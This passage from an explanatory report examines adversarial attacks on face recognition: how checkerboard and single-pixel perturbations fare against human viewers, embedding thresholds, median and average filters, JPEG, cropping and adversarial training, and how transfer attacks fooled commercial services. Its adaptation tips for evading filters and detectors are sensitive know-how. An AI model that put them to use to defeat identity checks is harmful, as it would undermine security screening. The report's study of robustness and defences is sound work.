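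People are poor judges of how well they recognize degraded faces. At 10 pixels between the pupils, participants in the *Peepers & Pixels* experiment were guessing, but their average confidence was 77%, and at 5 pixels it was still 70.7%. *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship* used blur to imitate distance in a test of face memory. Confidence became a worse guide to accuracy at long simulated distances, but not at moderate ones. Someone's impression that a degraded face is "clearly recognizable" is therefore weak evidence that it is, particularly if they already know whose face it is.

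### How much does it help to know the person?

Familiarity can matter more than image quality. *More than a sum of parts* describes a study in which participants matched photographs to poor security-camera images. Participants who knew the people pictured were right about 90% of the time, while those who didn't were significantly less accurate with the same images.

Knowing a face seems to help people mainly in using its overall arrangement. Searston and Carragher (2026), in *Identity in the spotlight*, showed viewers four circular fragments, each from a different quarter of a face. Three came from one photograph and the fourth from another, and viewers judged whether the fourth showed the same person. They did better with familiar faces when the fragments were in their natural positions, but not when the layout was scrambled. *Real-life experience with personally familiar faces enhances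 discrimination based on global information* also links familiarity to the use of coarse information, and its stimuli include faces blurred to remove local detail.

An alternating change leaves the layout of the face intact and mostly spoils fine detail, so a friend would probably still recognise the portrait when the change is too large for a stranger to match it. That may be enough for someone who posts pictures for friends, but a border officer has to match the face as a stranger would.

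People who don't know a face also differ in how well they can match it. In *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, police officers known for their skill at recognising faces averaged 90.3% on a difficult matching test, while students averaged 73.6%.

### Do people or classifiers fail first?

When Alparslan and colleagues ran their experiment, the evidence suggested that people recognised distorted images better than networks did. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested object recognition and found people more robust than networks to added noise and reduced contrast. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people and networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, but people did far better on noisy or blurred ones. Further training on distorted images brought the networks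 close to human accuracy, except at the highest levels of distortion.

Face networks of that period had similar weaknesses. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* (2017) reports that strong noise, blur and brightness changes worsened the performance of all four networks tested, while changes in contrast had little effect. No human viewers took part, so the comparison with people is indirect.

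The gap has since narrowed or closed for objects. *LAION-C* (2025) tests models on distortions that are unlikely to appear in their training data, such as mosaics and glitches. People still did better than most models on those two, but the best models matched or slightly surpassed people. When objects were partly hidden or the lighting had been manipulated, the models usually did better than people.

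Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared models with people using an existing set of human answers to distorted photographs in 16 categories. Whether people or models were more accurate depended on the distortion and its strength. Models were typically more accurate on clear images, while people were often more accurate under strong blur.

To compare different distortions, Xu and colleagues measure each by how much harder it makes the task for people:

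score = (L_distorted − L_clear) / s_clear

L is the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over participants, where p is a participant's accuracy, and s_clear is the standard deviation of the same quantity on clear images. As a simplified example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and s_clear is 0.5, the score is (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −4.2. Two distortions with the same score are equally hard for people, even if one is blur and the other is noise.

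This would be a fairer basis than grey levels for comparing attacks on faces. A uniform shift of 135 grey levels and a checkerboard of 135 are equal in size, but they probably reduce people's accuracy by very different amounts. An attack should be called identity-preserving only if it makes the classifier give many wrong names while its score stays close to 0.

Telling two similar faces apart takes much more detail than recognising a bird or a boat, so the object results can't set a limit for faces. *Machine Learning Techniques for Simulating Human Psychophysical Testing* compared people and models on faces drawn as coarse patterns of light dots, like those a visual implant might produce. Average human accuracy was similar to the best model's. Lowering the resolution therefore gave people no clear advantage, but it also removes information that a checkerboard leaves in place.

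### Where is the breaking point?

None of the experiments described here measured the size at which a checkerboard stops people from identifying a face, but arithmetic gives an outer limit. Once a is above 127, an alternating change of size a, with clipping, turns every value from 255 − a to a into pure white or pure black, so the original values can't be recovered from those pixels.

| Alternating change | Averages keep full contrast for values | Averages merge into one grey for values |
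| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 45 to 210 | None |
| 75 | 75 to 180 | None |
| 135 | None | 120 to 135 |
| 150 | None | 105 to 150 |
| 200 | None | 55 to 200 |
| 255 | None | 0 to 255 |

All other values keep about half their contrast. At 255 every photograph becomes the same black-and-white checkerboard, so nobody could recognise a face. At 200 only the darkest and brightest parts of the face remain, perhaps the pupils, dark hair and a few highlights. Many viewers would probably fail to recognise the face before that point. The largest change in attack F was 150, so the claim that its faces were still identifiable is plausible, but faces whose skin tones lie mostly in the middle of the scale could be close to unrecognisable.

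A proper test could use this procedure:

1. Take two photographs of each person on different days. Alter one and keep the other as the reference, so that viewers never see the original of the altered picture.
2. Apply alternating changes of several sizes, such as 0, 45, 90, 135, 170 and 200. Add uniform shifts and random signs of the same sizes for comparison.
3. Pair half of the altered photographs with the same person and half with someone who looks similar.
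4. Show the same pairs to people who know the faces and to people who don't.
5. Let each viewer see each person only once, since a clear picture would teach them the face.
6. Fix the size of the picture and the viewing distance, and save the files without compression.

Using celebrities makes it easier to test familiar faces. The police study used pixelated pictures of celebrities and their lookalikes, so viewers could not succeed just by recognising a famous hairstyle.

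The results need separate accuracy figures for matching and non-matching pairs, because a viewer who always answers "same person" gets every matching pair right and every non-matching pair wrong. Averaging the two rates gives 50%, as it should for someone who can't tell the faces apart.

One reasonable definition of the breaking point is the size at which this average has fallen halfway from its value on unaltered photographs to 50%. If viewers score 90% without an attack, the breaking point is where they score 70%. With 400 independent answers at that size, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Several answers from one viewer, or about one photograph, aren't fully independent, so a study would need more than 400 answers to get the same margin.

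A staircase would need fewer trials. Cui and Bex (2025) used one in *Facing distortion* to adjust how strongly they warped faces, while eight participants picked which of four warped faces matched an undistorted reference. With a checkerboard, the change would grow after correct answers and shrink after errors. But the rule Vida and Maurer used aims for 79% accuracy, and viewers might not reach that even on unaltered photographs if the pairs were as hard as those in the Kent test.

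The classifier should then receive the same files. If it starts to return wrong names at a change of 45, and strangers can still match faces about as well at 135 as with no change, an attacker has a wide range of sizes to choose from. If strangers' accuracy starts to fall at 60 instead, the range is narrow, and attack F is well outside it for strangers.

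## Do the results carry over to current face recognition?

Most current systems compare embeddings, unlike the Inception v3 classifier in the 38-face experiment, so an attack has to move the distance between two embeddings across a threshold instead of lowering confidence in a name. The attack also has to work after the system finds, crops and resizes the face, and the file may have been compressed before that.

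### Distance, margin and threshold

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 15 face recognition models. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and compared them by squared straight-line distance, which is twice the cosine distance. For each model, they chose the threshold that worked best on pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The threshold for ArcFace, a widely used model, was 1.432, a cosine distance of about 0.72.

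Suppose two photographs of Ana are 0.40 apart. The system matches them with a margin of 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32. The table shows what happens when someone alters one of the photographs.

| Photograph | Distance | Margin at 0.72 | Decision at 0.72 | Decision at 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.40 | 0.32 | Match | Match |
| Weaker perturbation | 0.62 | 0.10 | Match | No match |
| Stronger perturbation | 0.75 | −0.03 | No match | No match |

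The weaker perturbation removes 69% of the margin, but a system with a threshold of 0.72 still matches the photographs. The same perturbation prevents a match at the stricter threshold of 0.60.

Real thresholds vary about this much. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* lists a 2026 paper's match limits for ArcFace, which are 0.76 if the system may accept one impostor in 1,000 and 0.69 if it may accept one in 10,000.

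Two photographs 0.72 apart would match under the first threshold but not the second. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, so a success rate means little without its threshold.

### What does random noise do?

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models and three commercial services on photographs with 20 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, so guessing would be right about half the time.

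Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, and its standard deviations at the five strengths were about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 grey levels. The middle strength has almost the same L2 norm per pixel as attack D on the 38 faces, but lacks that attack's alternating signs. Impulse noise turns 3% to 27% of the pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

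| Model | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | JPEG compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| TransFace, a vision transformer | 99.8% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| AdaFace | 99.8% | 87.7% | 90.3% | 99.5% |
| TopoFR | 99.8% | 82.2% | 84.3% | 99.2% |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 73.1% | 72.9% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on clean photographs poorly predicted accuracy on noisy ones. TopoFR, the newest model in the test, did much worse with noise than ArcFace, which is five years older. In their introduction, Kang and colleagues attribute TopoFR's 82.2% to "light" noise, but that figure is the average over all five noise strengths, including heavy noise.

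Impulse noise at these strengths changes roughly 380 to 3,390 pixels in a 112-by-112-pixel face image. ArcFace still judged about 95% of the pairs correctly, so changing one randomly chosen pixel should hardly matter. The test did not search for the most damaging pixel, so it doesn't show how a single-pixel attack would affect these models, convolutional or transformer.

The same paper probably understates the strength of its salt-and-pepper noise, which turns pixels black or white, by a factor of 100. It gives a range of 0.01% to 0.5% of pixels, or about 1 to 63 pixels on a face of that size. These numbers seem to be fractions that should read 1% to 50%, because impulse noise did less harm while changing at least 3% of the pixels. The error could easily mislead someone interested in attacks that change only a few pixels, since one commercial service rejected every photograph with salt-and-pepper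 noise.

### When the service finds no face

With Gaussian noise, the commercial services often failed before they compared anything, because they could not find a face.

| Service | Rejected | Correct when accepted | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aliyun | 90.0% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.8% | 91.7% | 25.9% |
| Tencent | 48.9% | 95.9% | 49.1% |

The accepted photographs were presumably the less noisy ones, so the middle column makes the services look better than they are. How serious a rejection is depends on the use. A person who doesn't want software to identify them in their holiday pictures has succeeded if it finds no face. At a passport gate, a rejection probably sends the traveller to an officer, and an impersonator gains nothing from it.

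Kang and colleagues also gave damaged photographs to general-purpose models that accept images. GPT-4o mini was right 98.98% of the time, while two open models did little better than guessing. All four percentages they report would fit a test of 98 pairs, with GPT-4o mini getting one wrong. If the test was that size, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's accuracy is about 94% to 99.8%.

### Optimised changes can be much smaller

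Yang and colleagues used white-box attacks to look for the smallest perturbation that would change each decision. With an attack that takes many small gradient steps, the median limit for dodging was 1.1 to 1.8 grey levels per pixel value, depending on the model. Carlini and Wagner's slower attack, which minimises the L2 norm, needed a typical change of only 0.79 grey levels per value on ArcFace.

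Even the weakest Gaussian noise in the test by Kang and colleagues was about 25 times as large as that, and ArcFace withstood most of the noise. The square-root rule for random perturbations predicts such a gap. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so a random change should have to be about √37,632, or 194, times as large as the most effective change to have the same effect. For ArcFace, that is about 153 grey levels per value, well above the strongest noise in the test.

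### What do simple filters remove?

A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel on smooth skin from 72 to 200, and its neighbours are 70, 71, 72, 73, 73, 74, 75 and 76. The middle of the nine values is 73, so the filter changes the pixel from 200 to 73, close to its original 72.

The same filter works badly against a checkerboard. Among the nine pixels centered on a brightened one, five are brighter than before and four are darker, so the middle value comes from a brightened pixel. The reverse is true around a darkened pixel, so the pattern remains, though somewhat weaker.

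Averaging has the opposite strengths. A checkerboard raises two pixels and lowers two in every 2 by 2 block, so averaging the block cancels a change of constant size. If the sizes vary at random between 30 and 60 grey levels, their standard deviation is 8.7, and averaging four pixels halves it to about 4.

| Filter | One pixel changed by 128 | Checkerboard of 30 to 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 by 3 median | Almost nothing left | About 35 grey levels left |
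| 2 by 2 average | 32 grey levels across the block | About 4 grey levels left |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation of 1 pixel | About 20 grey levels at the centre | About 2 grey levels left |

These figures are for smooth skin without clipping. In very bright or very dark patches, clipping makes the upward and downward changes unequal, so averaging no longer fully cancels them.

Light blur barely lowers recognition accuracy on clean photographs. *FaceMoE* (2026) introduces a recognition model for low-resolution faces and reports its accuracy after blurring one photograph of each pair. A blur of one pixel lowered accuracy from 99.75% to 99.71% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and from 97.45% to 97.30% on AgeDB-30, a harder test with large age differences. A blur of five pixels lowered it to 76.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 55.9% on AgeDB-30. A system could therefore blur away most of a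 fine checkerboard with little loss of accuracy, but enough blur to remove a coarse pattern would also make recognition much less accurate.

Repairing single pixels also works well in published tests, though mostly on tiny images that don't show faces. Morshed and colleagues cite one method that denoises selected patches and stops 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, and another that restores 98.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The effect on clean images is less clear, because the review's table lists the first method as both altering and preserving them.

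### Cropping and resizing

When a system shrinks a photograph, the effect on a checkerboard depends on the method. Unlike averaging, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and drops the rest. Halving the image this way keeps every second pixel of every second row. In a checkerboard those pixels all have the same sign, so the grain becomes an overall brightening or darkening of 30 to 60 grey levels.

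Optimised perturbations behave differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) prepared three attacks against ArcFace on 3,000 celebrity photographs. They kept the recognition model the same and varied only how the target system found, cropped and resized the face. The resizing method made little difference, except that one attack barely worked when prepared for nearest-neighbour resizing.

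Cropping mattered much more. When the attack and the system used the same face detector, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded. When LowKey, the cloaking tool, prepared its changes for one detector's crop and the system used another detector, success fell as low as 22%. Croft and colleagues found that the network relied on different parts of the face in different crops. Overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

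The altered photographs slightly shifted the detected face region, and therefore the crop. For LowKey, this raised the similarity between the original and altered face from −0.58 to −0.30. A checkerboard doesn't depend on position in this way, because moving the crop by one pixel only swaps its light and dark squares.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for most of the finer patterns.

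JPEG compression removes fine grain only if the grain is weak. At a quality setting of 50, it rounds the strength of the finest pattern to a multiple of 99, the standard step. On smooth skin, a checkerboard that shifts each pixel up or down by 45 grey levels gives that pattern a strength of about 296, which rounds to 297, so the checkerboard largely survives. A shift of 5 grey levels gives a strength of 33, which rounds to 0, so the checkerboard disappears. Changing a single pixel by 128 spreads the change over all 64 patterns, each at a strength of 32 or less. Rounding removes most of the finer patterns and leaves a soft smudge.

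Morshed and colleagues cite a test in which compression at quality 20 cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method to 12.5% but left visible artefacts. Compression has little effect on recognition models' accuracy on clean faces. *FaceMoE*'s accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell by 0.15 percentage points at a JPEG setting of 30%.

### What if the attacker knows about the filter?

Yang and colleagues repeated their search for the smallest successful perturbation on defended models. The table shows the results for dodging attacks. Both measures of perturbation size are in grey levels per pixel value, and larger numbers mean the attacker needs a bigger change.

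| Defence | Accuracy on clean faces | Limit needed, many-step attack | Typical change needed, Carlini and Wagner's attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (15 models) | 98.2% to 99.7% | 1.1 to 1.8 | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.6 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 10.3 | 2.06 |
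| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 10.6 | 2.38 |

JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels looked useful against the many-step attack but gave no clear benefit against the stronger one. A filter that stops one attack may therefore work only because that attack wasn't designed to get past it. Kilany and Mahfouz describe ImageNet tests in which filters worked particularly well if the network had also been trained on filtered images.

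Croft and colleagues regained some of the lost success by optimising each perturbation over several face detectors and resizing methods at once, so that it did not depend on one crop. Against a system with a different detector, LowKey's success rate rose from 66% to 90%, with almost no change in image quality. The attack was weaker when the system used the original detector, but it still succeeded.

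An attacker can also avoid fine-grained patterns. *ID-Eraser* (2026) describes a tool that changes a learned representation of the face and then generates a new picture from it. Across four recognition models, the correct person came first in only about 30% of searches, and the researchers report that the protection held up under compression, noise and blur. For a checkerboard, the simplest adaptation would be larger squares, which survive 2 by 2 averaging but are also closer in size to the details that people use to recognise a face.

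In adversarial training, developers attack the network while they train it and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. This gave the strongest protection in Yang and colleagues' tests, but accuracy on clean faces fell from over 99% to between 85% and 91%. On the 6,000 standard pairs, a drop from 99.6% to 91.3% means about 520 errors instead of 24, more than most passport gate operators would accept.

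The training also covered only changes of up to 8 grey levels. Attack D changes every pixel by at least 30, so these results don't show whether adversarial training would help against it. Kang and colleagues found that existing defences, including adversarial training, brought only limited gains against ordinary damage such as noise and blur.

### What does hiding the score prevent?

A service that returns only "match" or "no match" hides the distance, so in Ana's example the attacker would not know that the weaker perturbation had made progress. If the classifier had returned only names, the single-pixel search on the 38 faces would probably have had no basis for choosing between its 56 trials, because even the best pixels did not change the name given to any face.

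Some attacks use only labels, but those in the ImageNet comparison above needed at least tens of thousands of queries per image. A limit on queries would slow them further.

Hiding the score protects much less against perturbations prepared on other models. Yang and colleagues used four face recognition models to alter photographs by at most 8 grey levels. They then submitted the photographs to two commercial services whose workings they did not know. On Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Tencent's service resisted better, but the researchers did not consider it reliable enough for security. These results describe the services as they were in 2020.

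In *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, Zhang and Sun (2025) use the same property for testing. They prepared a fixed set of altered faces that tend to fool many systems, so a tester only has to submit them and count the wrong decisions. They report that this is more than 200 times faster than searching for a new perturbation each time. The tester doesn't need gradients or distances, and a secret random seed can vary the set so that developers can't tune a system to it.

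An attacker who uses a fixed checkerboard and sees only matches can't tell whether a change of 45 nearly worked or had no effect because the system averaged it away.
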